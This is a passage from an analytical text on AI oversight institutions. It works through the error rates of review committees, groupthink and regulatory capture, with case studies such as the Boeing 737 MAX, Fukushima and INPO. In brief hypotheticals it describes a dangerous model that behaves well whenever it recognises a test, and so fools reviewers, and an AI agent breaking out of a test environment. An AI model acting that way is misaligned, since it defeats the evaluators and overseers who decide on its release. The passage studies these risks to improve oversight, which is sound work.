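Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves while they are racing each other. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that reducing harm requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, in which 73% of Americans feared AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought slower development would be good.

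The accord has weaker backing than the promises that hold in the models, because it lacks the penalties in Han and colleagues' arrangement and no company has said it will slow down if the others do. Its closest precedent is early Responsible Care, with the important difference that the AI companies have promised from the start to bring in outside auditors. Those auditors could help most with dangers the companies want to avoid, such as agents that break into other people's systems and expose the companies to lawsuits.

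Gan's model suggests a limit to what audits can achieve if developers remain free to set their own pace. Suppose audits were so successful that every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. Safer development makes speed less dangerous, so developers would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking all the computing power that had served customers. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on pace, the risk would be about 4%.

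## Deciding jointly: pooled judgement, vetoes and groupthink

Under a common rule on pace, somebody has to decide when development is going too fast or a model is too dangerous to release. Each developer or government could decide for itself, or several institutions could decide together as a committee. ARCHES argues that a committee would take fewer reckless risks, whether by accident or on purpose.

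### Risks that only one member wants to take

One of Critch and Krueger's objectives is "reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking", which means avoiding risks that appeal to only one member, such as endangering the public to advance a political programme. The other members would share the danger without caring about the programme, so they have a reason to refuse.

ARCHES describes one arrangement in which any committee member can start a safe shutdown, but elsewhere it leaves the rule open. Some systems might need every overseer's agreement before they shut down, and others might need only one overseer's command. The choice between these rules can matter more than the choice between a committee and a single institution.

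### Three reviewers

Suppose three institutions each send a reviewer to examine a new model. If the model is dangerous, each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If it is safe, each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If any reviewer can veto the release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. Under a majority vote, it gets through when at least two miss the danger, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. If all three must object to block the release, it gets through when at least one misses the danger, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

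| Who can stop the release | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer with no committee | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A committee that needs full agreement to stop a release is more than twice as likely to let a dangerous model through as a single reviewer. Giving each member a veto over release is an excellent safeguard, but it blocks more than a quarter of safe models. If one model in ten is dangerous, the veto is better than a majority vote only when releasing a dangerous model is at least 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The harm from a pandemic would easily meet that threshold, but the harm from bad tax advice probably would not.

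False alarms also become more common as the committee grows. With five members, a veto rule blocks 41% of safe models, and with ten it blocks 65%. Critch and Krueger worry that institutions sharing a system might stop it so often that it is no longer worth sharing. They also warn that someone could abuse the power to shut down a system that society depends on, so they suggest giving this power only to secure and trustworthy institutions and removing it on suspicion of abuse.

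These worries are smaller before release. If one reviewer blocks a safe model by mistake, it can go through another review next month, but shutting down a system that already runs hospitals could hurt people the same day. The case for letting one member stop a system is therefore strongest before people rely on it.

#### Reviewers who see the danger and keep quiet

The 0.8% figure holds only if every reviewer who notices a danger objects. Suppose each reviewer who notices it keeps quiet a quarter of the time because their own institution wants the release. If the three institutions have unrelated reasons for wanting it, each reviewer fails to object 40% of the time, and the dangerous model gets through in 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases. The committee still does much better than one honest reviewer, who would let the model through 20% of the time.

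Suppose all three institutions have invested in the developer, so their reviewers all keep quiet in the same 25% of cases. The model then gets through in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 25.6% of cases, which is more often than it would with one honest reviewer. The argument about deliberate risks therefore works only if the members have different interests. Developers racing each other may all want to release quickly, and adding a fourth to a committee of three would do little to help.

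### When any one institution can go ahead

Three institutions that govern separately can be in the same position as the committee that needs full agreement to stop. Suppose each has a copy of the same dangerous model and decides for itself whether to publish it. If any one of them publishes it, everyone can download it, so the probability that the model gets out is 48.8%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this general problem. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

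1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.2, this probability is 67% for five agents and 89% for ten. In the model, each agent wants what is best for everyone but estimates the action's value with some random error. The agent with the highest estimate then decides for the group, and that estimate is probably too high, even if no one is selfish or careless. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin. He released them in 1859, reportedly thinking a few rabbits could do little harm, and they became a national pest.

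A veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Putting the reviewers' 10% false-alarm rate into the formula gives the 27.1% in the table. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and mention the United Nations Security Council veto, although countries often use it to protect their own interests.

#### Remedies with and without a committee

Separate institutions can reduce the problem without exchanging anything. Before going ahead, each can ask what it would mean if all the others had considered the same question and decided against. In one version of the model, an agent deciding alone should act whenever its estimate of the value is above 0, but each of four agents should act only when its estimate is more than one standard deviation of their errors above 0. In the three-institution example, each would have to cut its own miss rate from 20% to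 about 7% to make the three together as safe as one institution. They also need to know roughly how many others could act, which is hard to find out when developers keep their models secret.

Agents that can communicate could hold a majority vote and obey the result. In the simulations by Bostrom and colleagues, this worked almost as well as having perfectly informed agents. National laws help less with problems that cross borders, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the action. But a joint decision can work even without a law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

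If only those able to take an action can vote on it, the vote is biased towards acting, because it excludes anyone who thought the action too dangerous to prepare for. A committee of leading AI developers would have this bias, since a company that had declined to build powerful models would have no seat. Members might also intend to ignore a result they dislike.

One objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because it offset too much deference to authority, but suspect that people remember the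 successes better than the failures. In AI, it seems sensible to treat reporting a dangerous model differently from releasing one, so a rule against releasing a model alone need not stop an employee from reporting it.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a more encouraging result about groups in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with a right answer. Each is right with probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

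Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of the voters are right, and this total approaches 1 as n grows. If each reviewer spots a danger 80% of the time, a majority of three misses it in 10.4% of cases, a majority of five in 5.8% and a majority of eleven in 1.2%. Extra people help here because the middle of the group determines the result of a majority vote, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the most extreme member determines it.

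Condorcet's result depends heavily on independence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who see the same evidence or learned the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never meet.

Suppose the three reviewers effectively share a single judgement in 30% of cases, perhaps because they all rely on the developer's own test report. The probability that a veto misses the danger is now

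0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.0656,

or about eight times as high as before. A majority vote suffers much less, and its miss rate rises from 10.4% to 13.3%. The veto loses more because its strength comes from one reviewer noticing what the others missed. Adding reviewers hardly helps either, since neither rule can get below 6% while they share a judgement that often.

Reviewers can make correlated errors even when each forms a separate opinion. Suppose one dangerous model in ten behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Each reviewer misses the danger in 92% of these deceptive models but in only 12% of the others, so the average miss rate is still 20%. The veto now misses 7.9% of dangerous models. With a majority vote, a thousand reviewers would still miss about one dangerous model in ten, because the same good behaviour would fool nearly all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy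 describes a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem in which even a huge group can't do better than its evidence.

Adding a different kind of evidence therefore helps more than adding votes. Three reviewers might do better if one tested the model's behaviour, another studied its internal workings and a third examined its training records. A model that behaves well in tests might still look suspicious in those records. Engineers face a similar problem with backup systems that can fail from the same cause.

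### What discussion adds and what it costs

Reviewers who talk to each other can share knowledge. A biologist, for example, might explain to the others why a harmless-looking answer about laboratory work is alarming. But discussion also makes their evidence more alike, and an error that one of them accepts may spread to the rest.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous models, and discussion halves that rate but also makes all three share a single judgement in 30% of cases. Under a majority vote, discussion cuts the share of dangerous models the committee misses from 10.4% to 5.0%. If any one reviewer can veto a model, discussion raises that share from 0.8% to 3.1%, because a lone objector becomes less likely.

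Experiments also give mixed results. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. Then, in groups of five, they had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses.

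A single group's answer, however, was no more accurate than the average of five people's separate guesses. The improvement came from combining the answers of several groups that had not talked to each other. Discussion made opinions more alike within each group but more varied between groups, so the groups' errors could still cancel out. For AI oversight, this suggests letting reviewers argue inside each institution but keeping the institutions from conferring until each has reached a conclusion. But estimating a tower's height is very different from judging a new model, and nobody in the audience stood to profit from a wrong answer.

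Whether social influence helps also depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups were more likely to improve after exchanging estimates if the first guesses had a long tail, with a few that were extremely high. A simple average gives those guesses a lot of weight, whereas social influence usually gives more weight to someone less extreme. When the guesses had no long tail, giving everyone an equal say worked better. Estimates of the damage from an AI catastrophe might well have a long tail, so discussion could improve them.

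If most people in a group start with the same bias, talking can make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in such groups move towards the most common answers, so they seem to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

#### Panels that judge AI systems

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to AI oversight. Two copies of an AI model argued opposite sides of a question about an unfamiliar technology, and judges decided which side was right. The researchers chose the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the subject.

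Among people who later discussed the question in groups, reading the debate raised the share of correct answers from 52% to 63%. After three to ten minutes of discussion, the share was 62%. When people read the debate and voted independently, the majority was correct 62.5% of the time, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. So discussion did no harm, but it didn't improve on reading the arguments and voting.

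When the judges were AI models, the panel's make-up mattered more. Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs and let them discuss each debate. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Panels of seven copies also did no better than panels of three. An overseer that asks several copies of one model to review a system may therefore learn little more than it would from one copy.

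Requiring panels of three copies to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Under this requirement, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 25% when the panel could remain divided.

Requiring everyone's consent to a release formally gives each reviewer a veto, but a lone objector may give in if the reviewers have to keep talking until they agree. In the three-reviewer example, exactly one reviewer spots the danger in 9.6% of cases. If that reviewer gives in half the time, the chance that the group approves the release despite the danger rises from 0.8% to 5.6%.

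A simple remedy is for each reviewer to write down a judgement, with reasons, before hearing the others. The committee can then discuss the objections and clear up false alarms, but only the person who made an objection can withdraw it. To do so, they must explain in writing what new fact changed their mind. This doesn't remove the pressure to conform, but it leaves a record of what each reviewer thought before the discussion.

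### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain why capable committees make terrible decisions. He compared American policy failures, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with successes such as the Marshall Plan. In the failures, he argued, advisers wanted agreement so much that they stopped examining the plan critically. They kept doubts to themselves, pressured dissenters and overestimated how much everyone agreed.

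Janis thought closeness among members was the main cause of groupthink. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* quotes his principle that the friendlier and more loyal the members of a policy-making group are, the greater the danger to independent thinking. Other conditions made groupthink worse, including isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushed a favourite plan and the lack of a methodical way to decide.

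Groupthink theory became much more popular than the evidence justified. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and laboratory tests and found much stronger support for some parts of the theory than for others.

Evidence that closeness causes groupthink was weak. An analysis combining nine laboratory studies found no overall link between a group's closeness and the quality of its decisions. In three experiments, members of close groups held back their doubts less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. People may find it easier to disagree with friends. A more critical article in The Psychologist found no empirical support for groupthink as a set of faults that arises in very close groups.

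The evidence about leaders was better. In four experiments, groups with domineering leaders tended to share fewer facts or consider fewer solutions. In one, members accepted the solution their leader had stated early but agreed with it less in private. Another study, not designed to test groupthink, found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority could decide.

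Case studies are harder to trust. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster and found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it. But researchers usually choose such cases because they already know the decision went wrong. Many studies also reused Janis's original examples, which can't provide an independent test of the theory he built from them.

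Critch and Krueger worried that collaborating institutions might come to see themselves as one large group. Most of the laboratory studies didn't really test this, because they created closeness in other ways, for example by putting friends together or telling strangers that they were compatible. One experiment came closer to testing it by having members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. These groups made poor decisions when they expected researchers to show training classes a video of any bad performance. Without that threat, groups with a shared identity did better than groups without one. Regulators and developers who meet every month may therefore work well together in quiet times but badly in a public crisis.

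An AI oversight committee can apply the better-supported findings with fairly little effort. The chair could speak last, and members could hear from outsiders before deciding. If one developer supplies most of the money or expertise, someone from outside that developer should probably run the meeting.

### When everyone is responsible

Critch and Krueger mention another danger of adding members, the diffusion of responsibility. Each member may do less because the others could also deal with the problem. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

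A reviewer might similarly skim a long test report because two other experts are reading it. If any one of the three can veto, the committee remains safer than one careful reviewer until each member misses more than 58% of dangers. Under a majority vote, it loses that advantage at about 29%. These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, but reviewers in a hurry may all skip the same difficult appendix.

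Holding people accountable for a decision seems to help prevent groupthink. In one experiment that Esser reviewed, groups played prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. When members expected to be held accountable, especially as individuals, they found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A later study found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women, so the result may not apply to all groups.

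A committee could make one reviewer responsible for hacking, another for biological weapons and a third for loss of control, and have each sign a public statement. But if each reviewer sticks to their own subject, only one person checks for each danger, and the chance of missing it returns to 20%. If each danger has a named lead and a second reviewer who checks for it separately, and either can veto, the chance falls to 4%.

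The second reviewer should run separate tests before seeing the lead's results. Otherwise the second review may only repeat the lead's mistakes. Separate testing takes the committee more time, and the developer has to give more people access to an unreleased model, which increases the risk of a leak.

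## When institutions depend on one another

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were heading towards each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A collision-avoidance computer told one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller in Zurich told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other crew's computer told them to descend, and they did. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger and tried to call Zurich, but maintenance work had shut down the main telephone line.

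Two of the pitfalls that Critch and Krueger list contributed to this accident. One was interference, because the controller and the computers all gave instructions meant to keep the planes apart, but together those instructions sent both planes down. The other was fragility, because Karlsruhe's warning depended on a telephone line in Zurich that was not working.

Overseers of AI could interfere with each other in much the same way. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a company's test environment. One regulator orders the company to shut the agent down immediately, and another orders it to keep everything running so that investigators can trace what the agent did. Each order is sensible, but the company's engineers may lose an hour deciding which to obey. Orders that agree can also cause trouble. Critch and Krueger point out that a shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI system may be dangerous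 when many systems use it at once, just as a hospital can manage when one doctor is sick but not when all of them are.

Sharing one institution makes governance more fragile, because a single failure affects every country. Suppose three countries each run a testing institute, and each institute has a 5% chance of being out of action in a given year because of a budget cut or a cyberattack. If the failures are unrelated, all three institutes are out of action together in about one year in 8,000. If the countries share one institute with the same 5% risk instead, they all lose their tests in one year in 20. Each country is as likely to lose its institute as before, but it can no longer use a neighbour's when that happens.

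Dependence can also do damage slowly, without any visible breakdown, as when a regulator that has worked with the same company for years drifts into regulatory capture.

### Accidents in tightly linked systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted.

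Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, where small failures in different parts combine in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows another so fast that nobody has time to step in. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely wrecks another.

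These properties also call for opposite kinds of management. People facing a confusing failure need freedom to improvise, which favours giving authority to those on the spot. But when events move fast, everyone has to carry out a planned response at once, which favours central control. Perrow thought no organisation could fully do both.

For linked overseers, this is mainly a warning about automatic links. Suppose ten countries agree that when one of them blocks an AI model, the other nine block it within minutes. They would stop a dangerous model quickly, but one country's mistake could switch off a system that hospitals in all ten use. If each country had a day to check the evidence first, mistakes would spread less easily, but so would correct warnings. It seems reasonable to share alarms automatically and let each overseer decide how to respond, except where a day's delay could be disastrous.

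Perrow's theory is hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. It also does not explain some major disasters. As Critch and Krueger note, Perrow himself concluded that the Bhopal gas leak, the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl nuclear accident involved serious management failures and were not inevitable.

#### Organisations that rarely fail

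Other researchers studied high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. Their examples included nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, several nuclear power plants and the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) air traffic control system. On a carrier, planes land about a minute apart on a moving deck, and even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see something wrong. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Carriers seem to offer a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma, since the crew follows strict routines in normal times and passes authority downwards when something goes wrong.

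Linked overseers could copy some of this, for instance by rehearsing an AI emergency together. But a carrier's crew has one commander and one purpose, whereas two regulators may answer to governments that want different things. Reliability also depends on how soon people learn of their mistakes. The FAA's air traffic controllers find out within minutes if an instruction was wrong. Its certification staff, who approve new aircraft designs, may wait years, and they approved the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. An AI overseer would probably learn quickly how to handle common break-ins by agents, but could go a decade without learning whether it can recognise a model capable of catastrophe.

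#### Safeguards that cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighter planes to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with headlights flashing. Connecting the alarms was a reasonable precaution, but it nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air.

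In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear facilities, Sagan described three ways in which extra safeguards can reduce safety. A safeguard can interact with the rest of the system and cause a failure. This happened in 1966 at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a metal plate added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. People can also leave the work to each other, as reviewers may when they share responsibility. And people who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

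For AI, the most obvious harmful interaction is theft. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and each overseer independently misses 20% of dangerous models. Each overseer also needs its own copy of the model, which adds a 0.5% chance that someone steals it and causes the same disaster.

| Overseers with a copy | Dangerous model gets through | A thief steals a copy | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
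| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Adding a second overseer helps, but adding a third makes things slightly worse. The best number depends entirely on the assumed figures. Overseers could reduce the second danger by examining the model on the developer's premises.

Greater risk-taking could undo the benefit of adding even one overseer. Suppose a developer's own tests miss 20% of dangerous models, and a government institute starts testing the same models and misses 30%. If the developer keeps up its standards, 6% get through both sets of tests. If it relaxes because the government is also checking, and its own tests now miss 70%, 21% get through both, slightly more than the 20% that got through before the institute started testing.

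### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, the FAA has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated part of this work to the manufacturers. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

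The delegation programme was supposed to cover low-risk, well-understood work, leaving the FAA to examine anything new or critical. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included the flight control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

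#### What the FAA didn't learn

Boeing's representatives were the FAA's eyes inside the company, but important facts stopped with them or with their colleagues:

| Year | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
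| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan, and investigators found no evidence that the FAA heard about it |
| 2016 | A representative worried about faulty sensor data and about pilots' ability to handle repeated MCAS activation | The representative raised this inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA |
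| 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual |

Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the simulator result alone might have changed the FAA's view of MCAS. Yet Boeing had no duty to share that result. The House Committee staff found that some of the representatives' other omissions did not break FAA rules either.

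Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times over the years and had described it as new. An international team of aviation authorities partly agreed, finding that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS" but that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. One office might know what MCAS did and another might know which sensor it used, but neither could see how dangerous the combination was. This resembles Perrow's complex interaction, except that some Boeing staff had foreseen the problem. An AI company could likewise send accurate reports about one model to a cybersecurity agency, a testing institute and a state regulator without any of them getting all the information, so someone has to be responsible for putting the reports together.

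#### What the inquiries concluded

The House staff concluded that the FAA had suffered regulatory capture. Their strongest evidence was that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing on rudder cable protection in the 737 MAX and lightning protection in the 787. Surveys also supported this conclusion. In 2016, 39% of the Boeing representatives who answered a company survey said they had felt undue pressure. In a later FAA survey, 56% of staff in the agency's aircraft certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety.

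A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was more restrained. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation system didn't give Boeing's representatives enough independence.

Capture explains well why experts were overruled, but it doesn't obviously explain everything else. An overworked agency with no ties to Boeing could also have missed MCAS if it received the information in pieces. These problems need different remedies. Protecting engineers from pressure does little good if they never receive the simulator result, and managers can still ignore engineers who have read the full set of documents.

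Congress tried to address both problems in a December 2020 law. The FAA now approves each representative directly and appoints advisers to keep in touch with them, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reported. The law also bans companies from putting undue pressure on these employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, and requires manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems. The FAA has since given manufacturers more guidance on identifying safety-critical information, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts*. The audit made 14 recommendations, and the inspector general's website lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft designs, which is closely related to the MCAS problem.

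A company can continue to influence its regulator improperly even after a disaster. After the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced these tests.

The FAA later found a fairly good way to decide whether to trust Boeing with a different task, the final check on each finished plane. It had taken this work back for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks, and the FAA compared their findings. The findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA announced that it would let Boeing do all the checks again, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*. An AI regulator could compare a developer's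 safety tests with its own in the same way, though a company that knows about the comparison has extra reason to be careful while it lasts.

Dependence between countries also made oversight of the 737 MAX fragile. Other regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's expertise and certification, so they accepted its mistake. But they had kept the power to ground aircraft themselves, and after the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada used it before the FAA did.

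### The regulator and the operator at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012 that the accident was "profoundly manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

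The main regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials often took jobs in the industries they had overseen. According to the commission, the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not require it to do so. Another public body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had earlier told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this.

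This was worse than the fragmented information about MCAS, because the regulators knew about the danger and helped the industry explain it away. More information sharing between Japan's regulator and TEPCO would not have helped much, but information from abroad might have. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site. The parliamentary commission thought the accident might have been prevented if Japan's regulator had passed these measures on to TEPCO and the company had adopted them.

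In 2012, Japan created a new regulator outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This removed one conflict of interest, but the new agency still had to hire people who understood reactors. Many of them came from the old regulator.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry is the best example of how companies can cooperate closely without undermining safety. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

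About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. They watch operators at work, interview employees and grade the plant on a scale from 1 to 5. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out which could happen elsewhere and warns the other members. Such a warning might have made a difference at Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody had effectively warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

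INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, but it has other ways to apply pressure. The political scientist Joseph Rees described them in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). At an annual meeting, chief executives see how their plants' grades compare with everyone else's, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The book's title refers to the companies' shared interest in preventing another serious accident at any plant, since one could turn the public against all of them.

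The industry's record improved. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, and one at most by the late 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980, and about 90% by 2002. No American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

#### How much the federal regulator explains

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. All the companies joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979. It keeps its own inspectors at every plant and limits how long each one stays at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Companies also had commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns.

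The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the commission worked together. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. Rees reports that people in the industry called the commission the "gorilla in the closet". INPO's advice carried more weight because a company that ignored it might have to deal with the commission.

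Both bodies can still miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining of less than a centimetre. INPO had not caught the problem on its visits, and the commission had agreed to let the company delay an inspection by several weeks.

AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by telling others how to run a plant better. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a frank account of a failure might reveal how an unreleased model works. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which encourages candour but leaves the public dependent on the federal regulator. An INPO for AI might still work for accidents that embarrass the whole industry, such as AI agents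 breaking into other people's systems. But it would need a powerful regulator behind it, and no US federal agency can shut down a dangerous AI model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

### How AI overseers depend on developers

AI overseers already depend on developers, much as the FAA depends on Boeing. Testing agreements are voluntary and often give limited access. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that outside evaluators, including national institutes, often get less access than a developer's own testers. Mehta proposes weighting hours of testing by access. An hour with access to a model's full internal workings would count as one hour, while an hour limited to sending questions and reading the answers would count as 0.2. These weights are only illustrative, but weighting hours this way would stop a company from presenting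 many hours of shallow testing as thorough scrutiny.

Overseers also compete with developers for expertise and computing power. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. An institute that can't match industry salaries will struggle to keep people who understand the newest models, and those who stay may hope for a job with a developer later. Institutes may also rely on companies for funding and computing power. When Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research in 2025, its backers included Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits. Such gifts support useful research, but an institute that needs them has a reason to stay on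 good terms with the donors.

#### Evidence of influence over policy

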